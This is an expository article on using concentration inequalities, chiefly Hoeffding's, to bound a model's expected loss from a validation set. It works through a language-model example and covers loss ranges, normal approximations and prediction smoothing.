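# Bounding a trained model's expected loss from a validation set: concentration inequalities and the range of the loss

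## What a validation set can say about expected loss

A validation set consists of examples that developers keep out of training and use afterwards to measure a model's performance. The model's average loss on these examples estimates its expected loss, which is its average loss on new data from the same source, but the estimate can be too low by chance. A concentration inequality bounds the probability that an average of random quantities differs from its expected value by more than a given amount. Applied to a validation set, it gives an upper bound on the expected loss, with a stated chance of error. The best-known such inequality, published by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1963, is simple to calculate, but its conditions need more care, especially the requirement that the loss lie between limits known in advance.

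### Terms

A *loss function* gives each prediction a number, larger for a worse prediction. The model's user chooses the loss function. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm, where a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the call-out, a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 kroner, and a correct prediction costs nothing. For language models the usual choice is the logarithmic loss. The model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the loss, measured in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of 3 bits.

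The *population loss*, L, is the model's expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution on which we want to evaluate it. The *validation loss*, L̂, is its average loss on the n held-out examples. We cannot observe L directly. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* compares it to the average height of a large population, which we cannot observe without measuring everyone.

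An upper bound on the population loss has the form L̂ + t, where t is the *margin*. The claim that goes with it is

P(L ≤ L̂ + t) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the *failure probability*, the largest allowed chance that the bound lies below the population loss. The *coverage* of a bound is the probability that it holds. A valid bound must have coverage of at least 1 − δ for every distribution its assumptions allow, not just typical ones, because the evaluator does not know which distribution produced the data.

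This is a *one-sided* bound, because it limits only how high the population loss can be. A *two-sided* bound limits the gap in both directions, |L − L̂| ≤ t. The usual construction gives half of δ to each direction, which widens the margin a little. Checking whether a model is good enough requires only an upper bound. Showing that one model beats another requires an upper bound on the first model's loss and a lower bound on the second's, as Seldin points out.

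### Three premises

The standard validation bound requires three conditions. The model must be fixed before the validation set is drawn. The validation examples must be drawn independently from the distribution of interest. The loss must lie between a known lower limit a and a known upper limit b for every possible example, not only for those in the validation set.

Let h be the model and X₁, …, Xₙ the validation examples. By the first premise, the examples had no influence on h, so given h they are still independent draws from the same distribution. With h fixed, the loss depends only on the example, so the n losses are also independent and identically distributed, with mean L. The validation loss is their average, so a concentration inequality bounds its distance from L with a failure probability below δ. This holds for whichever h training produced, so the overall failure probability is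 also below δ.

The n losses are independent only given h, because training is itself random and a poor training run would raise all of them together. Developers can set the validation data aside before training, as long as they choose it at random and it plays no role in any choice about the model. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, describes the procedure as a game in which a learner has to convince a verifier, and the one rule is that the learner commits to a classifier without knowledge of the test examples.

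Training losses are not independent, because the model is a function of all the training examples. Replacing one example may change the model and therefore every loss. Schmidt (2023), in *Testing for Overfitting*, attributes the failure of concentration results on training data to this dependence, and recovers independence by fixing the model before evaluating it on separate data. In an example from Seldin, a learner must predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, and the learner sees n random draws with their answers. It may choose any assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers, so it can always find one with zero training loss. But it has seen at most half of the students and can only guess about the others, so its expected error rate is at least one quarter. An inequality that treats the training loss as an average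 of independent draws cannot correctly account for this gap.

Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in the classification setting. That is fair, because experimenters can make sure they fix the model before using the validation set, and the error on each example is 0 or 1 by definition. For other losses, the limits need a separate justification.

### An example in numbers

We compare the methods using an invented example. A developer has a fixed language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and draws 10,000 documents independently from the distribution of interest. Each document's loss is the average logarithmic loss over its tokens, in bits per token. The 10,000 losses have an average of 3.0, a standard deviation of 0.5, a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 6. The developer sets δ = 0.05.

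Each document counts as one observation because the tokens within it depend on one another. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) made the same choice for the same reason in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. Counting documents fixes n at 10,000, however many tokens they contain. The population loss is therefore an average over documents, in which a short note counts as much as a long report.

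The values 1 and 6 are the lowest and highest losses observed, and we have no reason yet to treat them as limits of the loss. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit unless the developer alters the model's predictions or caps the loss. A model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would have a loss of log₂ 50,257, about 15.62 bits, on every token, so an upper bound above 15.62 bits would be *vacuous*, meaning no better than what one knows without data.

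### What the 5 percent refers to

Once the model is trained, its population loss is fixed but unknown. The validation loss varies, because a different draw of 10,000 documents would have given a different average. The probability in the bound is therefore over random draws of the validation set. Seldin recommends reading the inequality the other way round, as L̂ ≥ L − t with probability at least 1 − δ, which means that the validation loss falls below the population loss by more than the margin t in at most a fraction δ of draws.

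This means that if many people each drew 10,000 documents and computed a bound by the same recipe, at most about one in twenty would get a number below the population loss. It does not mean that, given an average of 3.0, the population loss has a 95 percent chance of lying below the resulting bound. That claim would need a prior distribution over possible population losses, which Bayesian methods supply. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that people commonly misread confidence intervals this way. If the 10,000 documents happen to be easy enough to make the bound wrong, the calculation may not reveal it.

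### Estimates, single losses and the normal approximation

The figure 3.0 is a point estimate. It is unbiased, meaning that the average of such estimates over many draws equals the population loss, but this doesn't limit how far off any one estimate can be. For a roughly symmetric distribution, the estimate will be too low about half the time.

The loss on the next document can also exceed a bound on the population loss. Hult, Zachariah and Stoica (2022), in *Diagnostic Tool for Out-of-Sample Model Evaluation*, fitted a model to California house prices and evaluated it on 150 further city blocks. The average error was around $35,000, but their limit on the error of a single new prediction, with a 10 percent chance of failure, was close to $80,000. Their limit for one new loss is one of the observed losses. With 10,000 documents and a 5 percent failure rate, it is the 9,501st smallest.

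This limit on a single loss does not require a known range, but a bound on the mean does. Suppose the losses on the worst 1 percent of documents became a thousand times larger. The mean would rise enormously, but the 9,501st loss would hardly change, because it is only the value at one position in the ranking. Expected loss is hard to bound mostly because it is sensitive to rare, extreme examples.

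The commonest way to put a margin on a validation loss ignores the difficulty. The central limit theorem states that the average of n independent draws, from any distribution with finite variance, approaches a normal distribution as n grows. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors on this basis for language model evaluations, treating the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen, infinite population of questions. In the running example the standard error is 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005. A normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5 percent of the time, so the one-sided margin is

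1.645 × 0.5/100 ≈ 0.008 bits,

for an upper bound of about 3.008. The two-sided version replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and has a margin of about 0.010.

That margin is very small, and it is probably about right if the distribution of losses resembles the sample. But the theorem describes a limit as n goes to infinity, not how close to normal the average is at n = 10,000, and the 0.5 is itself an estimate from the same documents. Suppose one document in 20,000 has a loss 400 bits higher than the rest, which average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Those rare documents raise the population loss to 3.02. About 61 percent of samples of 10,000 contain none of them. Such a sample looks just like the developer's and gives a bound near 3.008, which is too low. The nominal 95 percent bound would therefore hold only about 40 percent of the time. Without an upper limit on the loss, no sample can rule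 out such a case.

The normal approximation can fail even when the loss is only 0 or 1. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random and simulated 200 datasets for each accuracy at each of several sizes. With 100 questions, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time. That figure is an average over accuracies, which is a less demanding test than requiring coverage for every distribution. Langford objects to how the approximation behaves when the error rate is near its limits. A classifier with no errors on its test set has an observed variance of zero, so its normal interval has no width, even though a finite test cannot prove that the classifier is perfect.

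Bowyer and colleagues consider the normal method adequate for benchmarks with thousands of examples, and a guarantee can require only modestly more examples when the loss has a short range. Dive into Deep Learning calculates that estimating an error rate to within 0.01 at 95 percent confidence takes 10,000 examples by the normal approximation and roughly 15,000 by Hoeffding's inequality. The second figure is one-sided; the two-sided inequality requires about 18,400. Neither point helps much for the developer with 10,000 documents, whose losses are not zeros and ones.

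### Bounds computed on training data

Much of the theoretical literature on generalization derives bounds from the training loss rather than a validation set. Because the model depends on the training examples, such a bound has to hold for all the models that training might have produced, and it has to include a penalty for that range of possible models.

In Langford's simplest version, the evaluator divides a total weight of 1 among the candidate models before seeing any training data. If training then selects a model h with weight P(h), the quantity ln(1/δ), which governs the margin, grows by ln(1/P(h)). A model fixed in advance can have all the weight, so the added term is ln 1 = 0 and the result is the validation bound. Langford gives the example of a rule that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. At δ = 0.1, the interval for the rule's true error rate is 0.30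 to 0.47 if the days are test examples, and 0.26 to 0.51 if they are training examples and the rule had a prior weight of 0.1.

A weight of one tenth is much larger than a large model would usually get. Weights for large models usually come from the length of a compressed description of the model, and each bit of description halves the weight. Even at one bit per parameter, ln(1/weight) would be about 86 million for a model with 124 million parameters, compared with 3 for ln(1/δ) in the running example. Theory of Deep Learning's *Basics of generalization theory* gives the rule of thumb that a bound of this type is nontrivial only if the complexity term is smaller than the number of training examples.

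Lotfi and colleagues computed a training-data bound for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. The bound was 70.76 bits per token, while the model's validation loss was 4.35 and uniform guessing would have achieved 15.62. They obtained a non-vacuous bound, 12.12 bits, only by training a heavily compressed variant whose validation loss was much worse, at 10.53.

Compression has since improved. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports a certified gap of 0.26 nats, or about 0.38 bits, per token for a model with 247 million parameters. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to models drawn at random from a learned distribution. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), even the best of these are still significantly weaker for neural networks than estimates from held-out data.

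Training-data bounds may help explain why some architectures and training methods generalize, which a validation score cannot do. They also let every example be used for learning, which matters when data are scarce. But *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) tested training-data bounds on small synthetic classification problems, where they should have had the advantage, and the best held-out bound was still tighter. A developer with a large training corpus loses very little by holding out 10,000 documents, and the resulting bound does not depend on the size of the model.

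## Hoeffding's inequality: how the range sets the margin

For a model that developers fix in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that depends on only three numbers: the number of examples n, the failure probability δ and the range b − a. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L ≤ L̂ + (b − a)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The margin does not depend on the average or spread of the observed losses, so a developer can calculate it before drawing any documents. The proof is short and uses the range in only one step, and a wrong range invalidates that step.

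### Markov's inequality and the exponential

The bound fails when the validation loss falls short of the population loss by more than t, so we want to limit P(L − L̂ ≥ t). Let ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ be the losses on the validation examples, and let Yᵢ = L − ℓᵢ be the shortfall on example i. Each shortfall has mean zero and lies between L − b and L − a, an interval of width b − a. Their sum S = Y₁ + … + Yₙ equals n(L − L̂), so we need to limit P(S ≥ nt).

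The basic tool is Markov's inequality. If Z is a random quantity that is never negative, then P(Z ≥ c) ≤ E[Z]/c for any positive c. For instance, if the average income in a town is 30,000, at most a tenth of the residents can earn 300,000 or more, since otherwise they alone would push the average above 30,000. Sutherland (2025) notes in *Concentration Inequalities* that Chebyshev, Markov's doctoral adviser, proved the inequality.

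Markov's inequality gives a weak bound when we apply it directly. Seldin uses it to bound the probability of at least 8 heads in 10 flips of a fair coin and gets 5/8, while the true probability is about 5.5 percent. Applying it to a faster-growing function of the deviation can give a tighter bound. Using the squared deviation gives Chebyshev's inequality, which lowers the bound for the coin to 28 percent, and using the exponential gives Hoeffding's inequality, which lowers it to 17 percent.

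The gap between Chebyshev's inequality and the exponential method widens as δ shrinks. For a normally distributed average, Sutherland compares the margin each method gives on either side, measured in standard deviations. At δ = 0.1, the exact margin is 1.6, the exponential method gives 2.4 and Chebyshev's inequality gives 3.2. At δ = 0.00001, the three margins are 4.4, 4.9 and 316.

To use the exponential, pick any λ > 0. Then S ≥ nt exactly when exp(λS) ≥ exp(λnt), and the exponential is never negative, so by Markov's inequality

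P(S ≥ nt) ≤ E[exp(λS)] / exp(λnt).

Mathematicians usually name this step after Herman Chernoff, for a 1952 paper, but *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) traces it to a textbook that S. N. Bernstein published in 1927.

Independence now does its work. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and for independent quantities the expectation of a product is the product of the expectations:

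E[exp(λS)] = E[exp(λY₁)] × … × E[exp(λYₙ)].

This generally fails for dependent losses. If the validation set were one document copied 10,000 times, S would be 10,000 times a single shortfall, and the average would be no more reliable than one loss. Seldin stresses that the conclusion can fail as well as the proof, because the average of dependent variables does not always converge to its expected value.

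### Hoeffding's lemma

We still need to limit E[exp(λY)] for a single shortfall Y. Hoeffding's lemma does this for any variable with mean zero on an interval of width b − a. For every λ,

E[exp(λY)] ≤ exp(λ²(b − a)²/8).

The proof relies on the fact that a variable on [a, b] has a variance of at most (b − a)²/4. The variance is the mean squared distance from the mean, and the mean squared distance from any other point is at least as large. No value lies further than (b − a)/2 from the midpoint of the interval, so the mean squared distance from the midpoint, and therefore the variance, is at most (b − a)²/4. The variance reaches this maximum only when half the probability is at a and half is at b, because every value must then lie at one of the limits and the mean must be the midpoint.

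Wu (2025), in *Concentration Inequalities*, derives the lemma from this fact by studying the function ψ(λ) = ln E[exp(λY)]. At λ = 0 its value is ln 1 = 0 and its slope is E[Y], which is also 0. Its second derivative at λ is the variance of Y under an altered distribution, which multiplies the probability of each value y by exp(λy)/E[exp(λY)]. This reweighting cannot create values outside the interval, so the altered variance is also at most (b − a)²/4 for every λ.

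If a function and its slope are both zero at λ = 0, and its second derivative never exceeds K, then the function cannot exceed Kλ²/2. Setting K = (b − a)²/4 gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²(b − a)²/8, which is the lemma. Tsukamoto (2024) formalized the lemma in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, using a similar argument that begins with the limit on the variance, called Popoviciu's inequality.

The reweighting is also why the variance of Y cannot simply replace the range. A variable that equals 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise has a variance of about 0.001. At λ = ln 999, or about 6.9, the reweighted distribution gives the two values equal probability, and the variance becomes 0.25, about 250 times as large.

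The two-point distribution appears even earlier in another proof. The exponential function is convex, so its graph between a and b lies below the straight line joining its values at those points. Among all variables on [a, b] with a given mean, E[exp(λX)] is therefore largest for the one that takes only the values a and b. Sutherland gets the same result by comparing derivatives, and then needs to check the lemma only for a variable that is 0 or 1.

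### From the lemma to the margin

Putting the lemma into each of the n factors gives

P(L − L̂ ≥ t) ≤ exp(nλ²(b − a)²/8 − λnt).

This holds for every positive λ, so we can choose the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is λ = 4t/(b − a)². The result is Hoeffding's inequality:

P(L − L̂ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/(b − a)²).

Seldin points out that the best λ does not depend on the sample. This matters because the argument applied Markov's inequality to a fixed λ, and it would not cover one that somebody picked after looking at the losses. Finally, we set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for t:

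t = (b − a)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

In the running example n is 10,000 and δ is 0.05, so the square root is √(2.996/20,000) = 0.01224. A zero-one loss has a range of 1, so its margin is 1.2 percentage points. If a classifier misclassifies 10 percent of the validation examples, the upper bound on its error rate is 11.2 percent.

Prediction smoothing mixes the model's predicted probabilities with a uniform distribution, which can limit the logarithmic loss to a range of 22.25 bits. We assume the losses in the example come from a model smoothed this way. The margin is then 22.25 × 0.01224 = 0.272 bits, and the upper bound is 3.272 bits per token. This bound is much looser than the normal approximation's 3.008 bits, but still far below the 15.62 bits of uniform guessing.

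With these numbers, the best λ in the proof is about 0.0022, and the bound fails only if exp(λS) reaches 400. By the lemma, the expected value of exp(λS) is at most 20, so by Markov's inequality the probability of failure is at most 20/400, or 5 percent.

### The range as a stand-in for the spread

The Hoeffding margin is 33 times the normal approximation's 0.008 bits. To see where the factor comes from, write the margin as

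t = ((b − a)/2) × √(2 ln(1/δ)) / √n.

The first factor, (b − a)/2, is the largest standard deviation that a variable on [a, b] can have. For a range of 22.25 bits it is 11.125 bits, about 22 times the sample's standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The second factor is 2.45 at δ = 0.05, about 1.5 times the 1.645 in the normal approximation. So most of the extra width comes from assuming the largest possible standard deviation, and fairly little from the use of exponentials.

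In that worst case, half the documents would have the lowest possible loss and half the highest. Such a population would have a mean loss of around 11 bits, so 10,000 documents drawn from it would not average 3.0, as the developer's sample does. Hoeffding's inequality does not use this evidence. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022) describe Hoeffding's bounds as reasonably tight in a worst-case sense, but object that the intervals do not adapt to distributions with lower variance. Bounds that use the variance can be much tighter here, though they still need a known range.

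The 8 in the lemma cannot be any larger, because the lemma is sharp for the symmetric two-point distribution, as Wu notes. Even for that distribution, the final inequality has some slack, which comes from Markov's inequality. If the losses were fair coin flips, a shortfall of 0.01224 would be 2.45 standard deviations of the average, and the chance of one at least that large would be about 0.7 percent, not the 5 percent that the inequality allows. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved Hoeffding's results until 1995, when Talagrand inserted certain missing factors.

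For other distributions the lemma itself is loose. Atouani, Marchal and Arbel (2025), in *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions*, study the smallest number that could take the place of (b − a)²/4 in it. A *variance proxy* of a variable X with mean μ is any σ² for which

E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ.

Hoeffding's lemma states that (b − a)²/4 is always a variance proxy. The smallest proxy is at least the variance and can be much larger. For a zero-one loss with an error rate of 1 percent, the variance is 0.0099, and the formula that Atouani and colleagues quote from Kearns and Saul gives a smallest proxy of 0.107, against Hoeffding's 0.25. Using 0.107 would shorten the margin by about 35 percent. Atouani and colleagues also prove that the smallest proxy equals the variance for a variable spread uniformly over equally spaced values. On a fine grid, that variance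 is close to (b − a)²/12, and using it would shorten the margin by about 42 percent.

An unbounded variable can also have a variance proxy. If the document losses followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, they would be unbounded, but 0.25 would be a valid proxy and the margin would be 0.012 bits. However, a valid proxy depends on the shape of the tails, which 10,000 draws cannot establish. The range is cruder, but it can come from the definition of the loss, without any data.

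*Confidence bounds via the Chebychev and Hoeffding Inequalities* simulates the effect of this caution by comparing Hoeffding intervals with nominal 95 percent Student-t intervals, which use the normal approximation with a correction for small samples. In one population, 1 percent of the values were 1 and the rest were 0. With samples of 100, the Student-t intervals contained the true mean in only 63.6 percent of 10,000 trials. The Hoeffding intervals contained it in every trial but were almost five times as long on average. When 10 percent of the values were 1 and the samples had 400 draws, the Student-t intervals contained the mean in 94.9 percent of trials, close to the nominal level. The Hoeffding intervals again contained it in every trial, but they were more than twice as long, with no useful gain in coverage.

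### Two-sided bounds and truncation

The same proof with the signs reversed gives a lower bound, L ≥ L̂ − t, which also fails with probability at most δ. The probability that either bound fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, so allowing each side δ/2 keeps the total at most δ and changes ln(1/δ) to ln(2/δ). *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Sutherland, 2025) gives the upper, lower and two-sided bounds for the loss of a fixed model.

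In the running example, the two-sided margin is 0.302 bits, 11 percent larger than the one-sided margin of 0.272 bits. The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided bound has to come before seeing the data, because someone who chooses which one-sided bound to report after seeing the result has in effect used both.

The population loss can never exceed b, because no single loss can. If L̂ + t exceeds b, the developer can therefore report b instead. This does not reduce coverage, since it removes only values that the population loss could not have taken. Suppose a classifier makes 16 errors on 20 validation examples. The margin at δ = 0.05 is 0.27, so the upper bound on the error rate is 1.07. Truncation reduces it to 1, which is true but vacuous. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas include the truncation in their statement of the Hoeffding interval by intersecting it with [0, 1]. Truncation makes no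 difference in the language model example, because 3.272 is far below the upper limit.

### Changing units and misstating the range

Some presentations of Hoeffding's inequality cover only losses between 0 and 1. To use them for losses between a and b, the developer can subtract a from every loss, divide by b − a, apply the inequality and convert back. The margin will be the same as before, because shifting every loss by a constant doesn't change the range, and multiplying every loss by a constant multiplies the range and the margin by the same constant. For the same reason, changing units can't tighten the bound. In nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, the range of 22.25 bits becomes 15.42 and the margin becomes 0.189, which is again 0.272 bits.

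Overstating the range is different because it increases b − a without changing the losses. Suppose the developer cannot work out the exact limits and uses a safe range of 44.5 bits, twice the true one. The margin doubles to 0.545 bits. The bound remains valid, because losses that lie in an interval also lie in any interval that contains it. Sutherland makes the same point about variance proxies, noting that any number larger than a valid proxy is also a valid proxy. The only drawback is a looser bound, which the developer could offset by using four times as many documents.

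If the range is understated, the proof fails at the lemma's claim that no value lies further than (b − a)/2 from the midpoint. Without that claim, the proof no longer limits the altered variance to (b − a)²/4, so it no longer bounds E[exp(λY)]. Markov's inequality and the product of expectations still hold, since neither involves the range.

Consider a loss that is 500 on one example in 10,000 and 0 on the rest, so that the population loss is 0.05. An evaluator who believes that the loss lies between 0 and 1 calculates a margin of 0.012 from 10,000 examples. About 37 percent of such samples contain no examples with a loss of 500, so their validation loss is 0 and their upper bound is 0.012, which is below the population loss. The bound therefore fails about seven times as often as its stated failure rate.

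With the evaluator's λ of 0.049, the lemma would limit E[exp(λY)] to 1.0003, but its true value is 1.0023. The proof multiplies 10,000 of these factors, so the expected value of exp(λS) is about 16 billion, while the evaluator believes it is at most 20. The threshold for failure is still 400, so Markov's inequality gives no useful limit on the probability of reaching it.

*Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Czech Technical University in Prague, gives the range as ℓmax − ℓmin. These must be limits that hold for every possible example, but a reader could easily mistake them for the largest and smallest losses in the test set and so understate the range.

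A bound computed from an understated range can still be valid if the true losses have a small enough variance proxy. For example, if the losses were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, they would have no limits, but a developer who used any number from 1 upwards in place of b − a would still get a valid bound. The bound would then rely on an assumption about the shape of the distribution that Hoeffding's inequality does not make, and the developer would have to justify that assumption separately.

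## Where the range of a loss comes from

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the loss lies between limits a and b, and understating this range can make a bound fail with probability far above δ. For some losses, the limits follow from the definition. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so the developer has to create one by changing either the model or the loss, and the bound then applies to the changed model or the changed loss.

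### Guaranteed, reachable and observed limits

The word "range" can refer to three things. The *guaranteed range* is the difference between upper and lower limits on the loss that hold for every possible example. These limits follow from the definition of the loss and any restriction the developer has built into the model's predictions. The *reachable range* is the difference between the highest and lowest losses that this model can have on the distribution of interest. The *observed range* is the difference between the highest and lowest losses in the validation set. The observed range can't exceed the reachable range, which can't exceed the guaranteed range.

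In the running example, prediction smoothing guarantees that every document's loss lies between about 0.01 and 22.26 bits, while the observed losses run from 1 to 6. Nobody knows the smallest and largest losses that documents in the distribution can actually have. If the distribution contained only carefully edited English, perhaps no document would have a loss above 8 bits. But one document in a million might be a corrupted file with a loss near 20, and 99 percent of samples of 10,000 documents would contain no such file.

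Hoeffding's inequality would also be valid with the reachable limits, because its proof only requires that losses outside the interval have probability zero. A reachable range of 8 bits would cut the margin from 0.272 to 0.098 bits. However, a reachable range is hard to establish because it depends on the losses of documents that nobody has drawn. For example, a classifier that makes no errors on the distribution has a reachable range of zero, but a developer who knew this would not need a validation set. In practice the guaranteed limits are usually the only ones available, so "upper limit", "lower limit" and "range" refer to them from here on.

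### Losses that have limits by definition

The zero-one loss is the easiest case because its range is 1 for any model and any data. An average of zero-one losses also lies between 0 and 1, however many are averaged. For example, Lotfi and colleagues measured the share of tokens in each document that were not the model's most probable prediction, and the share that were not among its 10 or 100 most probable. Even a language model's loss therefore has a guaranteed range, for documents of any length, if the developer accepts an error rate as the loss.

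Unequal costs widen the range because the most expensive mistake sets it, even if the model never makes that mistake. For the fire alarm described earlier, the range is the cost of a missed fire, 3,000,000 kroner. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 36,700 kroner per example, or 18 times the cost of a false alarm.

Squared loss, (y − ŷ)², has an upper limit only if both the target y and the prediction ŷ have limits. *A Hierarchy of Risk Certificates for Representation-Based Prediction* (Kumar and Kargaran, 2026) treats the case where both lie in a known interval of width D. No error can then exceed D, so the squared loss lies between 0 and D². If a model's predictions can leave the interval, the developer can clip them to it. For an exam marked out of 100, a prediction of 104 becomes 100, which is closer to every mark a student could get. Kumar and Kargaran point out that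 clipping therefore cannot increase the squared loss.

Squaring makes the range large. For exam marks, D² is 10,000, and with 10,000 examples the margin is 122 squared marks. A model with an average squared loss of 25, or a typical error of 5 marks, gets an upper bound of 147, or a typical error of about 12 marks. This bound is still informative, since always predicting 50 guarantees only that the squared loss is at most 2,500. But the absolute error |y − ŷ| has a range of 100 and a margin of 1.2 marks, so a developer who can choose the loss function may prefer it.

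The range of the loss shrinks if the predictions can occupy only part of the targets' interval. If the targets lie between 0 and 1 and the model's output layer restricts its predictions to between 0.4 and 0.6, no error can exceed 0.6 and the squared loss cannot exceed 0.36. This limit is guaranteed by the model's design, and would not be if the developer had only observed that the predictions on the validation set fell between 0.4 and 0.6. The targets' interval must also be guaranteed. Exam rules fix marks at 0 to 100, but the highest river level on record is not an upper limit, because the next flood may exceed it.

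### Logarithmic loss

The logarithmic loss has a lower limit of 0, because no probability exceeds 1, but it has no upper limit. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the loss is 100 bits, and the probability could be smaller still. Averaging over the tokens in a document does not impose an upper limit, since one token with a low enough probability can raise the average by any amount.

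One could try to calculate an upper limit on a particular network's loss. The vocabulary and the input length are both finite, so there are finitely many possible inputs, and one of them must have the highest loss. Lotfi and colleagues considered a method of this kind, which other researchers had developed for unbounded losses. They rejected it and changed the model instead, because the calculated limit grows exponentially with the number of layers and is far too large to be useful for a large language model.

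### Prediction smoothing

Their method, prediction smoothing, mixes the model's probability for each token with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If the model gives a token the probability p, the smoothed probability is

p̃ = (1 − α)p + α/V,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the uniform distribution. The smoothed probabilities still add up to 1. In effect, uniform guessing replaces the model on a randomly chosen fraction α of the tokens.

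Since p is at least 0, p̃ is at least α/V, and no token's loss can exceed

b = log₂(V/α).

Since p is at most 1, p̃ is at most 1 − α + α/V, which gives a small positive lower limit, a = −log₂(1 − α + α/V). Subtracting it from the upper limit gives the range:

b − a = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α).

A document's loss is the average of its tokens' losses, so it lies between the same limits. For V = 50,257 and α = 0.01, the limits are 0.0145 and 22.26 bits, which gives the range of 22.25 bits in the running example.

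Because p̃ is at least (1 − α)p, smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most log₂(1/(1 − α)), which is 0.0145 bits for α = 0.01. The increase is close to this maximum for tokens that the model predicts well. Smoothing lowers the loss on tokens with a probability below 1/V, sometimes by a lot. For example, a loss of 100 bits becomes 22.26 bits. The smoothed model can therefore have a lower average loss than the original.

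### The best value of α

A larger α gives a narrower range and a shorter margin, but it moves the predictions further from the original model's. For 10,000 documents and δ = 0.05, three values of α compare as follows, in bits:

| α | Range | Margin | Largest smoothing cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.79 | 0.2299 | 0.1520 | 0.3819 |
| 0.01 | 22.25 | 0.2723 | 0.0145 | 0.2868 |
| 0.001 | 25.58 | 0.3131 | 0.0014 | 0.3145 |

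The upper bound can exceed the *unsmoothed* model's validation loss by at most this sum. The sum is not very sensitive to α when α is small, because the range depends on the logarithm of α, and dividing α by ten adds only about 3.3 bits. In the running example, the average of 3.0 already includes the loss added by smoothing, so the upper bound remains 3.272.

To find the best α, write c = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), so that the margin is c times the range. The term α/V in the lower limit is tiny, and we can ignore it. In nats, the sum of the margin and the largest smoothing cost is then

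c[ln V − ln α + ln(1 − α)] − ln(1 − α).

As α rises, the term −c ln α falls at the rate c/α, and the terms in ln(1 − α) together rise at the rate (1 − c)/(1 − α). The sum is smallest where these rates are equal, so c(1 − α) = α(1 − c), which gives α = c.

So the best weight α for the uniform distribution equals the square root that multiplies the range in Hoeffding's margin. For the developer it is 0.0122, which gives a sum of 0.2864 bits, only slightly lower than the 0.2868 bits for α = 0.01. With four times as many documents, the best α would be half as large.

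This rule assumes that every token's loss rises by the maximum. If the model predicts some tokens very badly, smoothing lowers the loss on those tokens, so a larger α may work better. But the rule depends only on n and δ, so the developer can apply it before drawing any documents.

### From a search over α to a fixed choice

Lotfi and colleagues, whose bounds used training data, tried eight values of α between 0.0001 and 0.5 and kept the one that gave the lowest bound. Because the data influenced this choice, the bound had to hold for all eight values at once. They therefore included the choice of α in the model's compressed description. Encoding one of eight options takes 3 bits, which is negligible compared with the description of a whole network.

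In a validation bound, choosing α from eight values adds ln 8, or 2.1, to ln(1/δ), which is only 3.0 in the running example. The margin at α = 0.01 would rise from 0.272 to 0.354 bits, which is probably more than the choice would reduce the bound. A developer can avoid this increase by tuning α on training data or on separate documents.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) let α vary from token to token in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. They gave the network a small extra layer that computes α from the preceding text, so that smoothing can be lighter where the model's predictions are reliable. After training, they tuned this layer on a subset of the training data to minimize the bound instead of the loss.

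The loss on each token then has its own range. Their bound treats tokens rather than documents as the data points and uses the root mean square of the ranges. This works because α depends only on the text before a token, so the range is fixed before the token is observed. Letting α vary by token gave noticeably lower bounds than the best single α. It would help less in the running example, because Hoeffding's inequality for independent documents needs one range that covers every document, and that range depends on the smallest α the layer could produce.

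Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, replaced the search with a formula. They considered a bound that adds C times the upper limit to the smoothed model's loss, for any positive number C, and found that the best guarantee comes from

α = VC/((V − 1)(1 + C)),

or about C/(1 + C). Since this value does not depend on the losses, the bound needs no allowance for a choice among several values. In their own bound, C is mostly the compressed size of the model divided by the number of training tokens. They give 1/9 as a typical value, for which α is about 0.1.

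With C set to c = 0.0122 from the running example, their formula gives α = 0.0121, almost the same as the rule above. The results differ slightly because they multiply C by the upper limit, not by the range. They also derive a simple bound on the total penalty, C ln V + √(2C) nats, but describe its second term as seemingly pessimistic. In the running example this bound is 0.42 bits, compared with 0.29 bits from the direct calculation.

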